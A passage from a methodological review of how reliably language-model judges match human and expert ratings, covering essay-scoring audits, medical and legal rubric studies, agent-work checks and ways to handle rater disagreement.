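| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 60% |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 17% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays or topics | 3,716 | 15% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 8% |

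A single run had a reliability of at least 0.80 for nine of the twelve judges, and the other three reached that level with the average of two runs. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the random variation, depending on the judge. It hardly affected severity, as each judge's average score at a temperature of 0 was within 9 points of its average at 0.7.

These reliabilities assume that the same judge scores every essay. If a score could come from any judge on the panel, the components imply a reliability of 0.60 for one run and 0.65 for the average of ten runs by the same judge. Averaging one run from each of the 12 judges would raise it to 0.95, so adding judges improves reliability much more than repeating one judge. However, the 12 judges' average score was 88 points below the human scores.

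*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other applications. One or two factors, most often the choice of judge, usually accounted for most of the variance. Temperature and further repetition mattered much less.

Averaging also did not make the judges as accurate as trained raters. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two raters in only one of the four sets of English essays.

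When the rubric was reworded, the order of the judges from most lenient to most severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. In English, tau was 0.56, below the required 0.80, so the English ranking may hold only for the original wording.

### Changes between model versions

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the average score on the Brazilian essays changed by more than chance would explain:

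| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer versions were not consistently more lenient or more severe, even within the Claude Sonnet series. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. All the judges ran on one hosting service, so changes in its software may have contributed to the differences. During the study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's, which left 11 judges for the English essays.

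Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a judge's severity but leaves its weighted kappa with human scores about the same. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, which refuted the prediction. This is partly because of how weighted kappa is calculated, since a constant offset from the human scores lowers it. When Nova became more lenient and its scores moved closer to the human ones, its kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.33.

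Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges ranked highest by kappa. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. Severity may still have a modest effect on the ranking, because the test could not have detected reversals below that threshold.

### Separate requests for each criterion

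Sunkavalli also tested for a halo effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences its scores on separate criteria. In the planned comparison, the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained raters, but the judges scored the Brazilian essays and the raters scored English ones. When judges and raters scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

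Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the correlation between criterion scores that remained after controlling for overall essay quality. Across six inexpensive judge models and 125 essays, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models.

Some of this drop may come from random variation. Random leniency in one run may raise all five of its scores together, while scores from separate requests vary independently. The test also did not measure whether the separate scores were closer to human scores on each criterion.

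### Calibration on human-scored essays

After the planned analyses, Sunkavalli tested whether a small set of human-scored essays, called anchors, could correct the judges' severity. The simplest correction shifts every score by the judge's average difference from the human scores on the anchors. Linear equating also adjusts the spread of the scores, and equipercentile equating matches scores by rank, much as RULERS does.

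The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on 400 other Brazilian essays, averaged over the judges:

| Correction | Anchors | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors gave most of the improvement. Equipercentile equating did worse than the simpler methods, probably because it fitted noise in the 100 anchors. The remaining error is large partly because a constant correction cannot change how a judge ranks the essays, and partly because the human scores contain errors.

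With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human scores, and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its average with 100 anchors lowered wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, down from 57%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

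Calibration worked better for averages over many essays. With 100 anchors for each version, it removed the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays.

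A correction for severity may not work with another rubric. When the judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five criterion scores, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Anyone who changes the rubric would therefore need to rescore the anchors and recalculate the correction.

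## Studies that compare prompted ratings with expert ratings

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by having it rate material that experts have already rated and measuring how closely the two sets of ratings agree. What counts as good agreement depends on how often the experts agree with each other. If two physicians give the same rating 75% of the time, a judge that matches one of them 75% of the time does as well as the other physician. The same figure would be poor if the physicians agreed 95% of the time. Many studies do not report agreement among their experts, which makes their results hard to interpret.

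### Clinical summary statements

Medical students who practise on virtual patients often write a short statement that sums up the case in medical terms. Stadler and colleagues had models score 122 of these statements, in English and German, from six internal medicine cases. The rubric has two yes-or-no components, which are whether the facts are correct and whether the statement identifies the patient. Four other components are scored from 0 to 2: using precise descriptors such as "acute", translating details into medical concepts, narrowing the possible diagnoses, and overall quality.

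Two experts had scored the statements for an earlier study. They practised on 25 statements, rated the full set independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed on every score. Only these consensus scores were available, so there is no figure for how often the experts agreed before the discussion.

The researchers ran four models between July and September 2025. Every prompt contained the rubric and the patient's case. The table shows each model's average agreement with the experts over the six components, measured with Gwet's coefficient:

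| Model | Rubric only | With "Let's think step by step" | With three scored examples | With examples, experts' reasons and "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Large | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Stadler and colleagues call the prompts with the "step by step" phrase chain-of-thought prompts. But they told all the models to output only scores, and they did not use any model's separate reasoning mode. The models therefore had little or no room to reason in writing, which would explain why the phrase alone hardly changed agreement. The gains in the last column probably come from the experts' reasons, which showed the models how to apply the rubric. The results for the best prompt are thus good evidence that explained examples help, but not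 that written reasoning does.

The phrase did make some models more consistent. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of exact agreement, was calculated over five runs of the same prompt. It rose from 0.59 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Mistral Large. The study does not explain why. More consistent models did not always match the experts more often. With the best prompt, Claude had a kappa of 0.99 and matched 71% of the expert scores, while Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.80 and matched 77%.

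With the rubric-only prompt, Mistral 7B's ratings seem much more consistent across runs by intraclass correlation (0.88) than by Fleiss' kappa (0.32). This may be because the intraclass correlation describes the average of five runs. The standard conversion gives about 0.59 for a single run. Stadler and colleagues suggest that gaps like this reflect a constant offset from the experts' scale, but that is less likely because such an offset cannot affect a comparison of a model with itself.

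Agreement also varied widely between components. With the rubric alone, Claude's agreement was 0.99 on identifying the patient but only 0.33 on descriptors and 0.41 on medical concepts. Examples with reasons raised its agreement to 0.71 on descriptors and 0.74 on medical concepts. With the rubric alone, Mistral 7B had the highest agreement of any model on descriptors (0.88) but almost none on identifying the patient (0.04).

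### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

For HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, so there is no shared rubric. To validate a model grader, researchers compare its "met" and "not met" verdicts with those of physicians. They calculate an F1 score for each of the two verdicts and average them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

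For the verdict "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician marked "met", FP is the number that only the grader marked "met", and FN is the number that only the physician did. Averaging F1 over the two verdicts prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) gives this reason for using the same measure. If physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria "met", a grader that marks all of them "met" is right 90% of the time, but its averaged F1 is 0.47.

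*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, compares model graders with physicians on 52 of the original English conversations. The physicians' verdicts agreed with each other at an averaged F1 of 0.728, slightly more than the graders' verdicts agreed with the physicians' (0.667 to 0.674).

In the Japanese set, two physicians rated 911 criteria with an agreement of 0.756. Their total scores for a conversation differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks, so moderate agreement on single criteria can leave large differences in the total. Where the physicians disagreed, the researchers settled on one final verdict. All nine candidate graders were stricter on average than these final verdicts. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit also scored Brazilian essays lower on average than humans did.

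These figures do not show that the graders applied the criteria, which is what Bagaria and colleagues tested with reversed versions.

Some medical studies report much higher agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. This percentage is not corrected for chance, so almost any judge would score high if most items had the same verdict. All the rated answers came from one model, GLM-5.

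A judge can do well on some criteria and badly on others, as Pakull and colleagues also found. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges improved agreement only a little. The paper recommends validating a judge against physicians' ratings on each criterion separately.

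### Short answers by school students

Hardy combined 890 results from eight studies that used the same ten questions, some on science and some on reading. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa between one model's scores and human scores on one question. The questions and students' answers come from a public competition held more than a decade ago. The newest model in the data is GPT-4.1 mini, so the analysis provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

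To find out what explains the variation, Hardy first transformed each kappa,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa_w}{1-\kappa_w}$$

and then fitted regressions that estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Agreement was lower on reading questions, with a coefficient of −0.21. On the original scale, this would lower a kappa of 0.75 to about 0.64.

GPT-style models, which generate text one word at a time, had a coefficient of −0.39 compared with encoders, an older type of model that reads the whole answer at once. In the paper's summary, Hardy reports this as a difference in agreement of 0.37, but the size of the difference depends on the starting kappa. A kappa of 0.75, for example, would fall to about 0.52, a difference of 0.23. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the coefficients, not their size.

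Even the direction of the difference may have little to do with the type of model. Researchers had trained all the encoders on human-scored answers, whereas about 490 of the 570 results for GPT-style models came from prompting alone. The regression partly adjusts for training method, but with so little overlap it can hardly separate the effect of training method from that of model type. A cautious reading is that models trained on a question's past scores agree with human scorers better than models that only receive a prompt.

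Agreement also seems to depend on how a study is set up. The median kappa was 0.45 in one study that contributed 360 results, all from prompted models, and 0.63 in another that prompted GPT-4. For several questions, agreement varied more between studies and training methods than between models. The analysis has no variable for written reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning helped.

Models did not agree more closely with human scorers on questions where the humans agreed more with each other, though ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For example, one question asked students to name a character trait of Rose, a girl in a story, and support it with a detail. The human scorers agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 0.968, but GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.495. Models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as a trait, although these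 describe a passing emotion and an action. Hardy tried more detailed instructions, the full story and prompts that asked for reasoning, and saw little improvement, but reports this only as an informal observation.

Published studies may overstate how well models do this task. Hardy found 75 studies that tested language models on these questions and excluded 65 because they did not report weighted kappa or left out some questions. According to Hardy, researchers who reported results for only some of the questions tended to omit the ones that were hardest for models.

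### Interpretations of interviews

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained raters scored 60 of these interpretations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations and briefly explained each score.

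The judge applied ready-made measures from Amazon's evaluation service, such as "faithfulness" to the text and "correctness", instead of the raters' criteria. Low agreement could therefore be due to the different criteria rather than to the judge applying its measures badly.

The judge and the raters ranked the five models in a broadly similar order (Spearman correlation 0.60), but with only five models, a correlation this strong is common by chance (p = 0.28). Both ranked the same two models lowest, and the paper concludes that such judges are useful for eliminating weak models. But two random rankings would have the same bottom two one time in ten, and one of these two models often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot.

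The individual ratings are more revealing. The table shows four cases of strong disagreement, with both scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Speaker's words | Model's interpretation | Raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | 4.22 | 2.00 |
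| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker has extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 |

In the first two cases, the judge penalized the sentence for adding something the speaker had not said, while the raters valued the inference. In the last two, it gave full marks to sentences that matched the topic but that the raters found thin or unsupported. The paper concludes that the judge rewards literal correspondence. The third case fits this conclusion poorly, because the quoted words do not mention extensive experience. The researchers selected these cases because the scores were far apart, so the cases show what kinds of disagreement occurred but not how often.

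### Reasons in human rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked whether LLM judges could replace a lawyer who evaluates explanations. Two automatic methods picked out passages of case text to explain a classifier's predictions of whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. A legal expert also picked out passages that supported the court's finding. A second expert then read all 30 sets of passages, three for each of ten cases, and decided whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

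Three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 answered the same two questions. The table shows their agreement with the second expert (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level), first without examples and then with four examples that included the expert's brief comments:

| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
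| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

The examples appear to improve Gemma's ratings and worsen Llama's, but with 30 sets of passages neither change is reliable. The 95% interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

The low agreement is still surprising, because many of the sets should have been easy to reject. The automatic methods often picked out broken fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28", while the first expert chose whole paragraphs. The second expert found that one method's passages met neither requirement in nine of ten cases, and the other's in seven of ten. A judge that rejected unreadable text would probably have agreed with the second expert on most of these. Namazov and colleagues also found that the models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

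Four legal experts developed the guidelines by discussing twelve trial cases, but only one rated the final sets, and that expert's ratings are the standard for judging Llama's. The study therefore cannot show whether another lawyer would have agreed with the expert more than Llama did.

### Bloom's 40 transcripts

AI developers also use judge models to rate how AI models behave. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a program from the AI company Anthropic that generates conversations to test for a behaviour such as sycophancy. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

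The researchers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers do not report how well the human scorers agreed with each other.

A correlation from 40 transcripts is imprecise. An approximate 95% interval uses the same transformation as Hardy's analysis,

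$$\operatorname{atanh}(r) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2/2}{n-3}}$$

and then converts both ends back with the function tanh. For n = 40, the interval is about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. The sample is large enough to show that Opus 4.1 ranks transcripts far better than chance, but it leaves considerable doubt about how much better it is than Sonnet 4.5. It also has only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any one of them.

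Two choices in the study probably raised the correlation. The researchers had refined the judge's prompts by correcting failures of these two Claude models. They also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, and correlation tends to be higher when scores vary more. It may be lower in a real test if most transcripts show little of the behaviour.

Correlation also doesn't detect a constant offset between the model's scores and people's, which would distort the share of transcripts scored 7 or above. Because the test relies on such thresholds, Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error.

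When language models scored 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models almost always gave a transcript the same score each time. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning.

### Rubric checks on the work of AI agents

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 yes-or-no checks, each applied to a long research report or to the full record of an AI agent's work on a programming task. A group of hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled every check. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the checks (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

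The prompt for research reports asked for "yes" or "no" followed by a brief justification, while the one for programming asked for the reasoning before the result. Nearly all 18 judges also ran with their built-in reasoning on, often at the highest setting, so the benchmark does not show how much reasoning contributed. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, for which guessing would score 50:

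| Rater | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best model judges did about as well as the people, although the comparison slightly favours the people because the final labels were based on theirs. The researchers had first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, as well as any that called for a subjective preference, so the results apply to questions with a clear answer.

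The strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. The average overlap in their errors was only 16% on research reports and 21% on programming. Some errors came from accepting partial evidence as enough, and others from adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict on programming, where it treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports.

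Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Putting four or five programming checks into one request lowered every tested judge's score, often by more than ten points. Telling judges to be strict raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on programming by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues ran these tests on a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 30 programming checks that the agent had failed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

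### Features of tasks with high agreement

These studies used different measures, models and experts, so their levels of agreement are hard to compare. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. In most of them, models agree with people more when the answer is stated in the text than when they must infer what the text means. In Hardy's analysis, agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions. On RuVerBench's research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on checks of format and 86.4% on checks of logic. Three of the four models that scored clinical statements with only the rubric were better at telling whether a statement identified the patient than at judging its descriptors.

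The overall rating of the clinical statements is an exception. It is the most subjective component, but Claude's agreement with the experts on it was at least 0.80 with every prompt, and Mistral Large's reached 0.92. Agreement on a subjective criterion can therefore be high, at least on a three-point scale.

Clarifying the rubric may not be enough to bring model judges closer to experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. By contrast, the explained examples in the clinical study contained the experts' own judgements, and they raised agreement for all four models.

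### Expert agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between two experts as the highest that a judge could reach. For correlations, the limit is higher than that. Suppose each expert's rating is the text's true quality plus an independent random error, and a single expert's ratings have reliability r. Two experts' ratings then correlate at r, but a perfect judge, which makes no errors, would correlate with one expert at

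$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r}$$

For the interview raters' scores on nuance, the correlation between raters (r) was 0.49, so a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.70 with a single rater. The average of three raters had a reliability of 0.74, so a perfect judge would correlate with that average at 0.86. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with one rater would match that rater better than a second rater does, but would still be below the 0.70 limit. The calculation assumes that each text has one true level of quality, which may be false when experts apply different standards.

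High agreement among experts makes a judge's errors easier to detect, but it does not mean that the judge will do well, as the question about Rose shows.

The agreement between experts is also an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. For *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, two physicians rated the quality of 70 conversations but had only 20 in common. The 95% interval for their rank correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.49, and the interval for the judge and the physicians ran from 0.07 to 0.46. These intervals are too wide to show whether the judge is as good as a physician or clearly worse. Everyone gave most conversations a 4 or 5, which left little difference in quality to rank.

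The causes of expert disagreement also affect whether the ceiling it sets can rise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes about 82% of the variation in physicians' verdicts to the particular case, and little to some physicians being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the case lacked information that could have settled the question, while genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. This suggests that adding the missing information could bring physicians closer to agreement, but the gain might be small. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and nearly all of the rest remained unexplained.

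## Validating ratings when experts disagree and no correct score exists

Suppose ten doctors compare the summary of the 71-year-old man with his notes. They must answer whether the notes support every statement in it. Six answer "no" and four answer "yes", because the summary blames his fall on low blood pressure. The split could have four causes:

| Cause | How it could split the doctors | What might resolve it |
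|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Some did not notice that no note gives a cause for the fall | A second reading |
| Vague criteria | The rubric does not say whether a reasonable inference counts as support | A clearer rule |
| Missing information | The doctors did not receive a hospital letter that explains the fall | The letter |
| Principled difference | The doctors apply the same rule but differ on whether the inference is reasonable | Perhaps nothing |

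*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses "ambiguity" for missing context and "vagueness" for a poorly defined concept. Either can leave a text with more than one defensible rating, as can experts differing on principle. Carelessness can also make ratings differ, but only by adding errors.

Before comparing an LLM judge with experts, researchers usually combine the experts' ratings into one gold label per text. Here the majority label is "no", regardless of why the doctors disagreed, so a judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong. That is correct if the four doctors who answered "yes" were careless, but if they drew a defensible inference, the judge is penalized for an answer that good doctors accept. Averaging also hides the reason for the disagreement. Three scores of 2 and three of 4 average 3 whether half the doctors overlooked the kidney test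 or the two halves disagree about how much it matters.

### Forced choices and response sets

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters for every rating they consider defensible. They call these ratings a response set. Raters are usually told to pick exactly one rating, which is called a forced choice. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are only "yes", only "no", or both.

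The argument for response sets is that the people who use the ratings should decide how to count borderline cases, where a rater chooses both "yes" and "no". A hospital that wants no doubtful claims in its records can count these as "no", while a researcher counting only clear errors can count them as "yes". With forced choices, each rater has already made that decision, and the people using the ratings can't tell how.

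Suppose four of the ten doctors accept only "yes", five accept only "no", and one accepts both but picks "no" when forced to choose. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways to combine such ratings, each with its own measures of agreement:

| Method | Result for the ten doctors | Typical comparison with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Most common forced choice | "No" | Share of texts with the same label, or kappa |
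| Shares of forced choices | "Yes" 0.4, "no" 0.6 | A distance between distributions, such as KL divergence |
| Every answer that at least half accept | "Yes" and "no" | Whether the judge's answer is among them |
| Share of raters who accept each answer | "Yes" 0.5, "no" 0.6 | Average squared difference |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 1 because one doctor accepts both answers. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this last method because it keeps the most information about what the raters consider defensible.

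Forced choices do not contain enough information to reconstruct the response sets. A split of four to six could come from ten doctors who each accept only one answer, or from ten who all accept both but had to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets are recoverable only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option such as "both answers are defensible" is enough. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible sets, or 15 if raters may mark only neighbouring scores, so a separate option for each is impractical and it is simpler to let raters tick several scores.

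### A judge that matches the choices but not the sets

Two judges answer the question about the clinical summary ten times each, both with a forced choice and with a response set:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Pick when both are defensible | Forced choices, yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4 | 5 | 1 | "No" | 4 to 6 |
| Judge P | 0 | 6 | 4 | "Yes" | 4 to 6 |
| Judge Q | 4 | 5 | 1 | "Yes" | 5 to 5 |

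The usual validation would select Judge P because its forced choices match the doctors' exactly. It would rank Judge Q lower because Q makes a different forced choice on the one borderline answer, even though Q's response sets are the same as the doctors'.

The share of answers that accept "yes" is 0.5 for the doctors, 0.4 for judge P and 0.5 for judge Q. For "no", the shares are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The squared differences from the doctors add up to

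$$(0.5-0.4)^2 + (0.6-1.0)^2 = 0.17$$

for judge P and 0 for judge Q. If a hospital returns any summary for which at least 80% of raters accept "no", the doctors would let this one through, and so would judge Q. Judge P would send it back. (The numbers follow an example in the appendix of Guerdan and colleagues' paper. It prints 0.6 instead of 1.0 for judge P's second share, which makes the reversal look smaller than it is.)

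### The size of the loss

Guerdan and colleagues compared methods of selecting a judge on 11 tasks, including rating the toxicity of comments and the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of AI-written text. They measured a judge's performance by how well its ratings served two later uses, deciding which texts to block and estimating what share of texts has some property. In the final version of their paper, which covers nine commercial models, judges selected through validation with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

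The details below come from an August 2025 version that used eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge rated every item ten times in both formats and was not allowed to give an explanation, so the results do not cover judges that reason in writing.

The judges resolved borderline cases in very different ways. The researchers estimated how often each judge also accepted the positive answer when its forced choice had been negative. For the fluency of summaries, this rate ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. In one comparison for toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges by response sets but seventh by forced choices.

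The datasets in these comparisons contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed a rate at which people would also have accepted the other answer, and varied it over the range they had seen in the judges. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under these assumptions, not a measurement from real experts. If people rarely see a second answer as defensible, the loss is smaller. Up to a rate of about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the shares of forced choices by KL divergence selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. This comparison worked well only when the judge's distribution was measured against the human one.

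But some loss remained even when the researchers assumed that people never accept a second answer, because the judges still had borderline cases that their forced choices hid. For fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collecting response sets for a whole dataset may be unnecessary. In the experiments, 100 items with both response sets and forced choices were enough to estimate how people pick one answer from a set. Using this estimate to correct the remaining forced choices worked almost as well as having all the sets. The correction assumes that all raters resolve a given borderline case with the same probabilities, which may not be true of experts. A cautious doctor might always pick "no" when both answers are defensible, while a colleague picks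 "yes".

Clearer answer options also save raters' time. In simulations with artificial data, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a task without the extra options. Careless ratings distorted the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, because they affected the human ratings in every comparison in the same way. But they also distorted estimates of how common a property was, mainly when the errors favoured one answer.

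### Clear and ambiguous texts in 14 codebooks

Response sets record indeterminacy but do not reduce it. Better wording of the criteria can remove the part that comes from wording. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on texts from 14 political science studies. For each study, they wrote a codebook for one yes-or-no label, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, used it to label 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), were prompted to reason step by step and labelled the same texts.

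The human coders had no training and did not discuss difficult texts, so that they had no more guidance on the rules than the models did. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive language in parliamentary speeches. Some labels were rare, which tends to lower alpha and explains part of this range.

To separate clear from ambiguous texts, Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside and looked at the other two. A text was clear if those two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. The researchers then measured how often the models matched the coder they had set aside. They also measured disagreement among the models as

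$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of models that answered "yes". The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The table groups the studies by how well the humans agreed:

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven with lower |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between humans and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
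| Models' match with the third coder, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with the third coder, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Gini among models, humans unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini among models, humans split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

A Gini of 0.250 is close to an 11-to-2 split among the models. With yes-or-no labels, the third coder on an ambiguous text is always in the two-person majority, so the models matched the human majority about two-thirds of the time.

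Subject experts also disagreed more on the texts that the models disagreed on. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists, who labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts gave matching labels 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, compared with 99% and 57% for the models. The sample is small, but it suggests that subject expertise does not resolve these disagreements.

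Nakamura and colleagues interpret the overlap between human and model disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the rules. Difficulty could also produce this overlap, since a hard arithmetic problem divides both people and models even though it has only one right answer. The overlap therefore shows where ratings are uncertain, but it cannot show that several ratings are defensible.

### A clearer codebook

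Changing the codebook gives more direct evidence. One task asked whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises dealt with the adversary's domestic politics. The revised codebook for this task had clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three people relabelled the same texts with it, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

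Most recent models also agreed more closely with the human ratings, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the new codebook. Longer rules may be harder for weak models to apply, so a clarification that helps experts may not help every model judge.

The human gain probably overstates the effect of the wording. The coders had written the revised rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so they may have shared an understanding that the codebook did not contain. The models had no memory of the first round, so their gain is better evidence that the wording mattered. Their gain also contrasts with the result in *Agreement Without Alignment*, where clearer rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with people. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the people who clarified the rules also supplied the labels,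 so the new rules could convey their judgement to the models.

Improving the criteria therefore removed some of the disagreement that had made it seem that no correct score existed. An alpha of 0.64 still indicates considerable disagreement, and the study does not measure how much of it comes from careless reading, missing context or principled differences.

Changes that raise agreement can also lower validity. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting keywords, which anyone can repeat perfectly but which may miss the concept being measured. A medical rubric that defined "thorough" as "at least 100 words" would likewise make the ratings almost perfectly consistent but nearly useless. For the Cold War texts, the researchers had one check against this, the labels from the original study. With the revised codebook, they disagreed with those labels about as often as with each other,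 so there is no sign that the new rules moved them away from the original concept.

### Reporting a range instead of a label

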